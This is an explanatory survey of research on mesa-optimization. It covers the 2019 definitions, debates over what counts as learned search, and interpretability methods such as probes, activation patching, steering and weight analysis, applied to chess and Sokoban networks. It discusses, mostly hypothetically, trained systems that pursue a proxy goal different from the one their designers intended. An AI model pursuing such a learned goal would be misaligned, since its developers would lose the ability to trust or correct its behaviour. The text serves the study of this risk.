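# Model organisms of learned internal optimization: training neural networks that search, plan or learn inside themselves

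## What does it mean for a trained network to optimize, and why build one on purpose?

In 2019, a group of AI safety researchers gave the name mesa-optimization to a possible by-product of machine learning, in which a training process that searches for a good program may settle on one that does its own search. A conventional chess program compares many moves before it picks one because programmers wrote that comparison into it. Researchers have investigated whether ordinary training can produce something similar without anyone programming it, mainly by training small systems and looking inside them. They call these systems model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

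### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image or codes that stand for words. It multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each available move in a game. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The intermediate values, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

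Training sets a network's weights. Programmers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment such as a game and receives rewards for some outcomes, rather than being given correct answers. Training makes the choices that led to more reward more likely.

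Network designs differ in how much computation they can do in sequence. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries activations from one step to the next, which gives it a working memory and lets it take several steps on one input. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a whole sequence of items together and lets each position draw information from others. Its fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another within a single forward pass.

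### The definitions of 2019

The field still uses the vocabulary that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues supplied in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, plans, strategies or anything similar.

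Gradient descent fits this description, since it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer, and calls the loss or reward the base objective. If gradient descent produces a network that also fits the description, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its own candidates is the mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer and a meta-optimizer is one level above. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm and doesn't imply that the weights contain a separate agent.

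Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training and is whatever criterion happened to give good results there. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that the two need to agree only on the training data, and that this can happen in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until a maze has a blue door. Whether anyone has trained a planner that learned the wrong goal is a separate question from whether training produces planners at all.

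The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. By this definition, most image classifiers are likewise products of optimization that do no optimizing themselves.

### A delivery robot, built twice

Suppose a robot carries parcels on a map with four places: a depot, two junctions A and B, and a customer. Five streets join them. The drive from the depot to A takes 2 minutes, and from A to the customer another 2. The drive from the depot to B takes 3 minutes, and from B to the customer another 3. The cross street between A and B takes 2 minutes.

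One version of the robot uses a lookup table with twelve entries, one for each combination of current place and destination. Each entry gives the next street to take. When the robot is at the depot with a parcel for the customer, the entry is "street to A". Once it reaches A, the entry is "street to the customer". Training could have filled in all twelve entries by rewarding fast deliveries.

The other version is a planner that stores no routes. It reads a list of the streets open that day, generates every route that visits no place twice, adds up the minutes for each, and takes the first street of the quickest route. There are four candidates from the depot to the customer: through A (4 minutes), through B (6), through A and then B (7), and through B and then A (7). The planner picks the 4-minute route and drives to A, as the table does.

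When all five streets are open, you can't tell the two robots apart by watching them drive. If the street between A and the customer closes, the table still sends its robot to A and into the barrier. The planner rules out two of its four candidate routes, compares the remaining two, which take 6 and 7 minutes, and goes through B. The planner has a search space (routes) and an explicit objective (total minutes), so it is a mesa-optimizer if training produced it.

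A bigger table could also handle closed streets. Five streets that may each be open or closed give 32 patterns, so the table would need 384 entries instead of twelve. Fifty streets would give more than a quadrillion patterns, while the planner's instructions would stay the same length. But a simple rule can also find a detour without search, by taking the open street that points most nearly towards the destination. On this map, if the rule first leads to A, the robot turns at the barrier, crosses to B and arrives after 7 minutes, one minute later than the planner. A successful detour is therefore evidence against a fixed table, but much weaker evidence for search.

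In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said he defines optimizers by their internals because a model that searches and a model made of heuristics (learned rules that map features of the input to an output without search) can behave identically throughout training and then generalize very differently. The host objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour ought to be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that it selects mostly on behaviour, but said that when two internal designs score equally well, the training process's bias towards some designs, such as simpler ones, decides between them. He said that estimating that bias requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside.

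### How strict should the definition be?

Other researchers soon objected that the 2019 definition leaves out too much. Humans were the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, because evolution produced them and they have goals of their own, but the forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* points out that people do most things without listing options and scoring them. The post also describes a simple network in a maze game with keys and chests. Going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward, so the network may learn only that and go wrong in a new maze, even though it does no search.

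In the discussion below the post, a co-author of the 2019 paper was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but thought it worth keeping the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it. Another participant defended explicit optimization as a useful category, arguing that a prisoner who plans an escape for one hour a day is nearly as great a security risk as one who plans all day. Similarly, a system that searches only some of the time can still matter for the reason Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

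Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, argued that the 2019 definition is narrow for a different reason, which is that it covers selection but not control. A selection process can generate many candidates, evaluate each, and commit to one at the end. A controller, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, has only one attempt and corrects itself as it goes. A missile that steers by formula towards a modelled target therefore does not qualify as an optimizer, however reliably it hits. A chess program does both selection and control, because it has to play one real game well and does so by searching through possible games.

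A further objection is that optimization comes in degrees. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, from a winter 2022 research training programme, compares current networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster probably runs no tree search in that second. The move comes from rules of thumb shaped by years of slower calculation, so the result approximates a search. If networks work similarly, a researcher who looks inside one should expect a messy mix of heuristics with some search-like parts, rather than a clean search module.

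The choice of definition has already affected whether researchers called a network an optimizer. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. By these definitions, they found a plan inside their game-playing network but concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. After a closer look at the weights, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, called the same network "a model organism of mesa-optimization". The change came partly from new evidence and partly from treating the strength of an activation as a kind of value.

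It seems best to keep the strict meaning of "mesa-optimizer" and name the weaker properties separately. Look-ahead means that the network internally uses future states or moves, whether or not it compares alternatives. Learned search requires the network to evaluate several candidates and select among them. Planning means choosing an action by forming future action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. A network can therefore have look-ahead without search, and showing that it does is a real finding, though a smaller one than showing search.

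### What the 2019 paper predicted

Hubinger and colleagues also asked when training should produce a mesa-optimizer, and their answers are specific enough to test, at least in direction. The main one concerns variety. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. A network that can do x bits of searching when it runs costs training f(x) bits to build, and whatever is left goes into tuning heuristics, spread over all N situations. Each situation then benefits from a total of

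(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. If every bit of run-time search costs c bits to build, so that f(x) = cx, the total becomes P/N + x(1 − c/N). It grows with x as soon as N exceeds c. In a uniform environment tuned heuristics win, and in a varied one search does, up to the limit of the network's computing power. The authors describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The weakest is surely that each situation needs a completely separate policy, because real situations share structure, and shared structure is what a good heuristic exploits.

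Pressure for compact solutions should have the same effect. A general procedure for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn through a long maze. The paper suggests that if training strongly favours short descriptions, even a single complicated maze might produce a network that can solve mazes in general.

They also expected tasks with many branching, multi-step choices to favour search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training a network on it need not produce search. Chess and Go have far too many positions for simple rules to be enough, and the best programs of the time relied on hand-written tree search. They thought an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that played chess well without such help would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Predicting human behaviour might have a similar effect, since people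 deliberate and a network may need to reproduce that deliberation to predict what they do.

The paper's one absolute prediction about architecture is that a tabular model, which learns each output separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. It expects mesa-optimizers to be more likely in networks that can express a wide range of algorithms, such as recurrent networks. Memory should help too, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. Capacity has opposing effects, since a larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, but a smaller one is under more pressure to compress. The forum version of the argument, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, makes these effects easier to see by treating "algorithmic range" and a limit on size as separate factors.

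Tight limits on running time should discourage learned search, because they favor work done in advance during training. A search procedure that programmers have already built in should also discourage it, because the network then has less to gain by learning its own. Gradient descent may also fail to find a search algorithm that the network could implement, because it moves by small improvements and a partial search algorithm may work no better than none.

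*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, by contrast, predicts that networks without recurrence trained on mazes, chess or small packing problems will use heuristics that borrow pieces of the standard algorithms, and will not rediscover the algorithms themselves. The reason is that such a network cannot call the same module repeatedly. To run a step ten times, it needs something like ten copies of that step in successive layers, which is a poor use of limited space.

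The conditions proposed in 2019 have no thresholds, and they conflict in a transformer. Search is favoured because it is a compact, general procedure, but the fixed number of layers strictly limits the time available for it. It is therefore hard to tell from one network's success or failure which condition was responsible. Experiments are more informative when they change one thing at a time, for example by training the same network on few mazes and then on many, or by adding recurrence while keeping the task the same.

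### Growing a specimen

In biology, a model organism is a species that scientists study because it is convenient and because some of what they learn applies to other species. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared the AI version to mouse studies in which researchers create a disease in the laboratory to understand it. A model organism of learned optimization is a network that someone has made or chosen because it shows such optimization clearly.

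How a network came to optimize affects what it can show about training. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, ranks demonstrations of AI failures by realism. Behaviours that researchers trained in directly rank lowest, because they show only that a model is capable of them. Behaviours rank higher if they emerge under specially favourable conditions, higher still if they emerge under normal training, and highest if they emerge despite training designed to prevent them. The same scale applies to learned search. A network with tree search written into its architecture, such as the TreeQN agent that Hubinger and colleagues mention, is an optimizer by design, so it provides no evidence about what training produces unaided. A network trained only on rewards, or only on correct answers, provides better evidence of that.

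Researchers have tried to train several kinds of system under the label of learned internal optimization. Some train agents to plan, which means searching over sequences of moves for one that earns reward from the environment. The leading case is the box-pushing game Sokoban. Others train networks to search graphs, which are sets of points with links between them, such as mazes. The network has to find a route through the graph, though it may never travel that route itself. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues set out to train small transformers on mazes written as lists of connected squares, and named memorization, heuristics and real search as the possible outcomes.

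The remaining line of work concerns learners that fit data in context. Such a network receives example pairs of inputs and outputs in a single input and must work out the rule that links them to answer a new case, with no change to its weights. If it searches, it searches a space of rules, and its objective is a good fit. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought the nearest thing to a mesa-optimizer was a network of this type that appeared to run its own reinforcement learning procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2025 that fitting a line in context is not agentic behaviour. That seems right, so evidence that a network optimizes when it fits a line meets the 2019 definition as written but doesn't show that training produces planners.

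For several years, researchers produced far more theory about mesa-optimizers than examples of them. Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately kept to theory. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems and thought that inducing one in 2019 would take an artificial set-up. They also doubted that anyone could recognize one, because researchers could learn little from a network's internals and had no precise general definition. Experimenters who took up the topic mostly studied whether agents learn the wrong goal, and left open whether those agents searched internally.

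The internals of a small network are easier to study. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Their Sokoban network has 1.28 million weights, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small, a very small language model by current standards. Puzzles such as mazes also help because ordinary algorithms can compute the correct solution, so researchers know what a search would have to find and can look for traces of it.

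*Clarifying mesa-optimization* is sceptical that much of this will transfer. It suggests that learning how future models plan from toy chess networks could be about as fruitful as learning how adults plot to take over the world from how babies plan their hand movements. In the comments, though, one of its authors agreed that toy models are better than nothing, and had already trained some small networks for this purpose but hadn't yet had time to look inside them.

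## How can one tell search from well-learned pattern recognition?

The two delivery robots drive the same routes while all five streets are open, although one looks up each turn and the other compares whole routes. Nobody wrote a trained network's algorithm, so researchers have to infer it from four kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, these are how the network behaves, what researchers can read out of its activations, what happens when they change those activations, and what the weights compute. The weaker kinds take less work to gather, and for large networks they are often the only evidence available.

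### Behaviour

The simplest behavioural test is to give a network more time. Extra steps should help a search that had not finished, but they do nothing for a lookup table. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a Sokoban agent solved more levels after being forced to stand still for five turns, which gave it 15 extra internal steps. A gain like this shows that the network computes step by step and had more to do, but not what the steps are for. A network that marks squares near a target and spreads the mark outward by one square per step would also benefit from waiting, even though it doesn't compare any options.

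Researchers can also pick inputs on which rules of thumb should fail. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela, a strong chess network that can choose a move in one forward pass. The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. This removes puzzles with an obvious answer, but Leela may solve the rest with better rules of thumb rather than search. Failure on hard inputs doesn't show that a network isn't searching, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes cases in which a chess network's look-ahead works normally but learned habits override its result.

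Testing a network on larger problems than those in training reveals if it relies on a fixed table, but not if it relies on a local rule like the delivery robot's rule for detours, which works on a map of any size. Failure on larger problems can also mislead, because the network may already have a procedure that could solve them. Taufeeque and colleagues got a Sokoban network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying certain weights by 1.4, which kept its longer paths stable. A purely behavioural test would have missed the procedure the network already had.

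High scores can also hide what an agent responds to. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference, so quirks of layout were not driving its moves. When they added a key that opened nothing, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal, Chen and colleagues argue that studying behaviour is not enough in general, because an agent may fail for lack of ability rather than lack of the goal, and an agent with a different goal may behave well because that serves its goal.

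### A formal score for goal-directed behaviour

Some researchers have tried to make the behavioural approach exact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a candidate goal, written as a utility function U that scores outcomes, MEG measures how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it chooses at random.

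This requires a model of what pursuing U looks like at every level of competence. For each average utility that an agent could reach, they use the most random behaviour that reaches it, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision in situation s, that behaviour picks option d with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s))

where the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. If there are n options and the system's actual behaviour is π, the score is

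MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over situations and over the choices that π makes in them. With several decisions in a row, the terms add up, and U has to include the value of what can follow.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. With the best-fitting β, the model chooses cheese as often as the mouse does, which requires exp(2β) = 4, or β = log 2, about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that walks away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19,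 because β may be negative.

The score measures how unlikely it is that the system does well (or badly) on U by accident. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four and found that even optimal behaviour then scored lower, since more policies do well on an easy goal. The score also depends heavily on what U may refer to. If U may refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because some U rewards exactly the actions it takes.

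Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One problem is deciding whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Another is that if there is no cheese in the grid, every behaviour scores zero, even that of a mouse that desperately wants some. The second problem seems less serious, since MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence. Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder, and, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, the same problem arises for anyone who looks for goals inside a network.

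A more basic limit is that MEG can't distinguish search from pattern recognition, because its formula uses only the probabilities of the system's choices. The delivery planner and the 384-entry table that covers every street closure therefore get the same score for fast delivery. MEG can show that a system behaves as if it were minimizing minutes, but not that anything inside the system represents minutes or compares routes.

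### Reading the future out of activations

The usual tool for looking inside is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information out of a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations at one place, and label each saved set with the fact that they hope to find. Bush and colleagues labelled every square of a Sokoban board with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or with "never". They could assign these labels only after watching the rest of the episode, so a probe that predicts them is predicting the future. For each label k the probe computes a score

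l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 activations belonging to that square and w_k is a learned list of 32 weights. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Most squares never see a push, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. To prevent this from looking like success, they scored each label separately and averaged the results.

With five labels, such a probe has only 160 adjustable numbers. It needs to be this simple because a powerful classifier could solve the puzzle itself if it could recover the board from the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) includes the same restriction in its definition of a world model to keep the definition from becoming trivial.

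Two comparisons help show where the information comes from. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, where it did worse. If it had done as well, finding future moves inside the network would have meant little, because they would have been easy to read from the position. Jenner and colleagues trained their probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. It found the target square of the move two turns ahead 15% of the time, compared with 92% in the trained network. This rules out the possibility that the architecture makes future moves readable without any learning, just by mixing information from across the board.

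A failed probe does not prove that a network lacks the information, because the network may represent it in another form. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, for which "mine" and "theirs" are often more natural labels for the squares than "black" and "white". A researcher who probes only for colour may need a more complex probe, or may wrongly conclude that the network does not track the board.

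A probe that predicts a model's later outputs does not show that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict what the model will print several steps ahead, because the current number determines all the later ones, but the model only ever has to add two. Similarly, when the table robot stands at the depot with a parcel for the customer, its table already determines that it will drive to A and then on to the customer. A probe could learn to read the later street from the robot's present state, even though the robot does not use that street in any decision until it reaches A.

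If a system behaves predictably in a predictable world, its present state determines its future, and a probe may simply learn that relationship. The comparisons with the raw board and the untrained network make this less likely, but they can't rule out that training produced the information as a by-product that the network never uses. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the interviewer, Filan, that with the probe alone he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about mechanism.

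### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by interfering with that information. The crudest method is ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component and measuring what gets worse. Almost any damage makes a network worse, so the drop in performance has to be compared with the drop from other changes. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often ruined its play, but random changes had similarly large effects, so the experiment didn't show that this direction in particular mattered. A more precise experiment zeroed a single number that controls how much one square draws on another. This did more harm than zeroing all 4,095 other such numbers in the same component.

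Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one, which differs in a detail that changes the right answer. The researcher then runs the clean input again, but replaces the activation at one place in the network with the activation from the corrupted run. If the answer gets worse, the original activation carried information that the network needed and that differed between the two inputs. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the right move. Their average fall for one key square was 1.88, which is enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

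Patching results depend on the choice of corrupted input. If the two positions differ in many ways, activations will differ everywhere and the result will provide little evidence about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to each position and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They reasoned that such a change matters to a player who looks ahead but not to one who judges by appearance. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, adds that patching can miss effects that are spread over many components. In Leela, probes detected the opponent's replies in places where patching did not conclusively show that the network used them.

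Steering is meant to produce a particular new behaviour instead of a failure. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The agent did this far more often than when they added random vectors of similar size. This is better evidence than a drop in performance, because many changes can break an agent but few can make it carry out a different, complete solution.

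Being able to steer a network's next move by editing a component does not show that the component holds a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tested how often they could change their network's next move by editing different groups of channels (a channel is a set of activations with one value for each square). Editing channels that hold only the immediate next action, and so contain no plan, worked 99.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for channels that hold the longer path. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that showing a component is causally relevant does not establish what role it plays.

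Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter requirement for language models. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that fit with it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of "Austin" may well cause the model to write "Austin", but the model would have written "is" anyway. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun that follows. If suppressing the model's representation of "accountant" makes "an" less likely, that representation influenced the choice of the earlier word.

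### Reading the weights

An intervention shows how a network behaves only on the inputs tested. The weights are the same for every input, so an algorithm read directly from them should hold in general. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of their Sokoban network and labeled each one with what it seemed to represent. They then worked out what operation each set of weights connecting the labeled channels performs. The board image passes through two layers with no nonlinear step between them, so they could multiply those layers' weights together with the next set and see which patterns on the board activate a channel.

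An interpretation like this can be tested by editing the weights. For example, knowing which weights extend a path by one more square led to the factor of 1.4 that made the 40×40 level solvable.

This kind of evidence can still mislead. People choose the names, and the researchers found no description that fitted 21 of the 96 channels. An explanation may be right about the parts it covers but leave out one that matters. Whether to call the procedure a search is also partly a question of definition, so examining the weights can't fully settle it. The method also takes a lot of work. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the best-known explanations of a large language model's internals hold only for the prompts researchers tested them on.

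### Three requirements for planning

Bush and colleagues define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Unlike older definitions in reinforcement learning, theirs does not require the agent to have an explicit model of its world, so it can apply to a network trained only on rewards.

Probes mainly provide evidence about whether plans form, especially when researchers apply them repeatedly. Bush and colleagues decoded the Sokoban agent's plan after each of the 15 extra internal steps and found that it grew more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still building it. Evidence that plans control actions has to come from interventions, such as steering the agent onto the long route.

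Evaluation is the hardest of the three requirements to establish. Bush and colleagues show cases in which the decoded plan follows a promising route, runs into an obstacle and then changes, but they describe this evidence as qualitative. The agent may have dropped the plan because it predicted a bad outcome, or it may have started from a crude guess that later steps corrected without scoring anything. A more direct test would alter only the predicted consequence, for instance by making the network represent a wall where there is none, and check whether it abandons plans that lead there. Researchers could also look for the weights through which a bad outcome weakens the steps that lead to it, which Taufeeque and colleagues report finding. Behavioural tests can't establish any of the three requirements separately because they bear on all of them at once.

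### One line or several?

An agent could meet these requirements with one plan that it keeps repairing, whereas search requires choosing among several. Suppose that a chess network has often seen a knight sacrifice followed by checkmate with the rook. In a similar position, it may activate both moves together, and the rook move may be part of what makes it choose the knight move. Patching would detect this look-ahead, but the network could have learned the two moves as a single pattern and not considered any alternatives. Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

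The delivery planner shows what a comparison would look like. Its best route, through A, takes 4 minutes, and the route through B takes 6. Suppose a researcher could edit its internal figure for the street from A to the customer, which is 2 minutes. Raising the figure to 3 should not change the planner's choice, since the route through A would still take 5 minutes. Once the figure passes 4, the planner should switch to B. If the researcher also lowers the internal figure for a street on the route through B, the planner should switch at a lower figure for the street from A. If a system represents only the route it is about to take, there is no reason to expect it to switch at the point where the other route becomes faster.

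Filan suggested blocking one of two winning lines in a chess network to see whether it switches to the other. Jenner replied that his team had briefly tried something similar on a few puzzles with the chess network Leela. When they interfered with one winning move, Leela's estimate of its chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as if the network needed only one of the two moves. The team never ran this as a full experiment.

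Cruz examined 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is partly because the probabilities must add up to one, so making one move less likely makes others more likely. Still, the result suggests that each first move depends on its own continuation, which is more than look-ahead along one line. Cruz adds that the experiments cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

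*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a language model's internal state contains about a correct branch the model did not take, and divides this by how much it contains about an unrelated decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean that the state contains no more information about the alternative than about the decoy. For one small model, the ratio was 7.6 on short path-finding problems and 1.45 on long ones. Because this evidence comes from decoding, it shows that the model holds information about the other branch, but not that it considered that branch when choosing.

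The most direct test so far involved editing a network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues gave their Sokoban network a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in its activations, and within a few steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers zeroed the weights connecting the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network therefore selects between routes that it represents at the same time. Whether it selects the better one depends on what makes a route's activation strong.

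## Can a game-playing agent learn to plan from reward alone?

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. Many mistakes are permanent because the player cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the player from reaching the rest of the level.

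In the version of Sokoban that most researchers use, the board is a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount for each move, and the level ends after about 120 moves. An agent that always goes for the nearest point will sometimes block its way to the other 13, which are three for the remaining boxes and 10 for finishing. The reward depends only on where the boxes go and how long that takes, so planning earns no direct reward.

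### How the network works

By 2019, several research teams had built game-playing networks that contained the outline of a planning algorithm, such as a tree of possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network without such a structure could learn to plan. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, which uses reward but doesn't give the network a model of the game or a planning procedure. They called their design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

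The first part of a DRC is an encoder, which turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square. It uses convolution, which calculates a square's new numbers from that square and its neighbours. The weights are the same everywhere on the board, so whatever the network learns about corridors in one corner also applies in the others.

The encoded board then goes to a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. Each layer has a memory, again with 32 numbers per square, which it updates as follows:

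c_new = f·c_old + i·tanh(u)

h = o·tanh(c_new)

Here c is the memory, u is the new content the layer could write, and h is the output. The gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, control how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it writes, and how much of the result it outputs. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The layer computes u and the gates by applying convolutions to the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer.

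Before each move, the network runs its three-layer stack three times on the same board. Each run is called a tick, and the three ticks make nine layer updates. Each update draws on squares one step away, so detailed information can travel about nine squares per move. The layers also receive averages and maximums over the whole board, which give them a rough summary without delay. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

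A final stage turns the grid into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. Training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the estimate, and less likely if it led to less. No part of the training teaches the network to predict the next board. The usual version, with three layers and three ticks, is called DRC(3,3).

### What training on reward produced

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on 900,000 levels and tested it on levels that it had not seen. They trained six other designs on the same game:

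| Network | Relevant feature | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | many convolutional layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | fewer convolutional layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | learned simulator of the game | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM | memory without a board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | built-in tree of moves | 1% | 57% |
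| VIN | built-in procedure for spreading values across a map | 12% | 56% |

The designs with built-in planning did worse than plain convolutional networks, though built-in planning can help when it fits the task. On a simpler game that involved only walking to a goal, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC, but the DRC eventually overtook it. The ResNet's 96% shows that a network can solve nearly all ordinary Sokoban levels without memory, so a high score is weak evidence that a network plans over time.

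The researchers therefore made harder sets of levels. The "medium" set contained levels that a small trained DRC had failed ten times, and the "hard" set contained levels that a DRC(3,3) had failed ten times. Their best agents solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones. A conventional tree search, guided by a small DRC, solved 94% of the hard levels but took 10 hours, compared with less than 48 minutes for the network alone.

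The researchers also varied the number of training levels, which bears on the 2019 prediction that varied environments favour learned search. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. This is some evidence against the idea that small networks generalize better because they have to compress, but the larger network also had three times as much computation per move, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of computation time. The researchers measured only scores, so it remains unclear whether a network trained on fewer levels plans less.

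Two other results looked more like planning. When the researchers used seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5 points, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. When they made trained DRCs stand still for up to ten turns at the start of a level, success on medium levels rose by about 5%. The LSTM without a board layout gained nothing from waiting.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 and released their network. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Six idle turns at the start raised its success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, close to the original finding. Its success rate fell slightly with more than 16 idle turns.

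The extra time mainly prevented greedy mistakes. On levels that the network could solve only after idle turns, going without them led it to push its first box onto a target about four moves too early. This earned a point but could make the rest of the level impossible. Levels that required more idle turns tended to have longer solutions, but the number of idle turns required hardly depended on how many positions A\*, a standard search program, had to examine, so if the network does search, it probably uses a different method.

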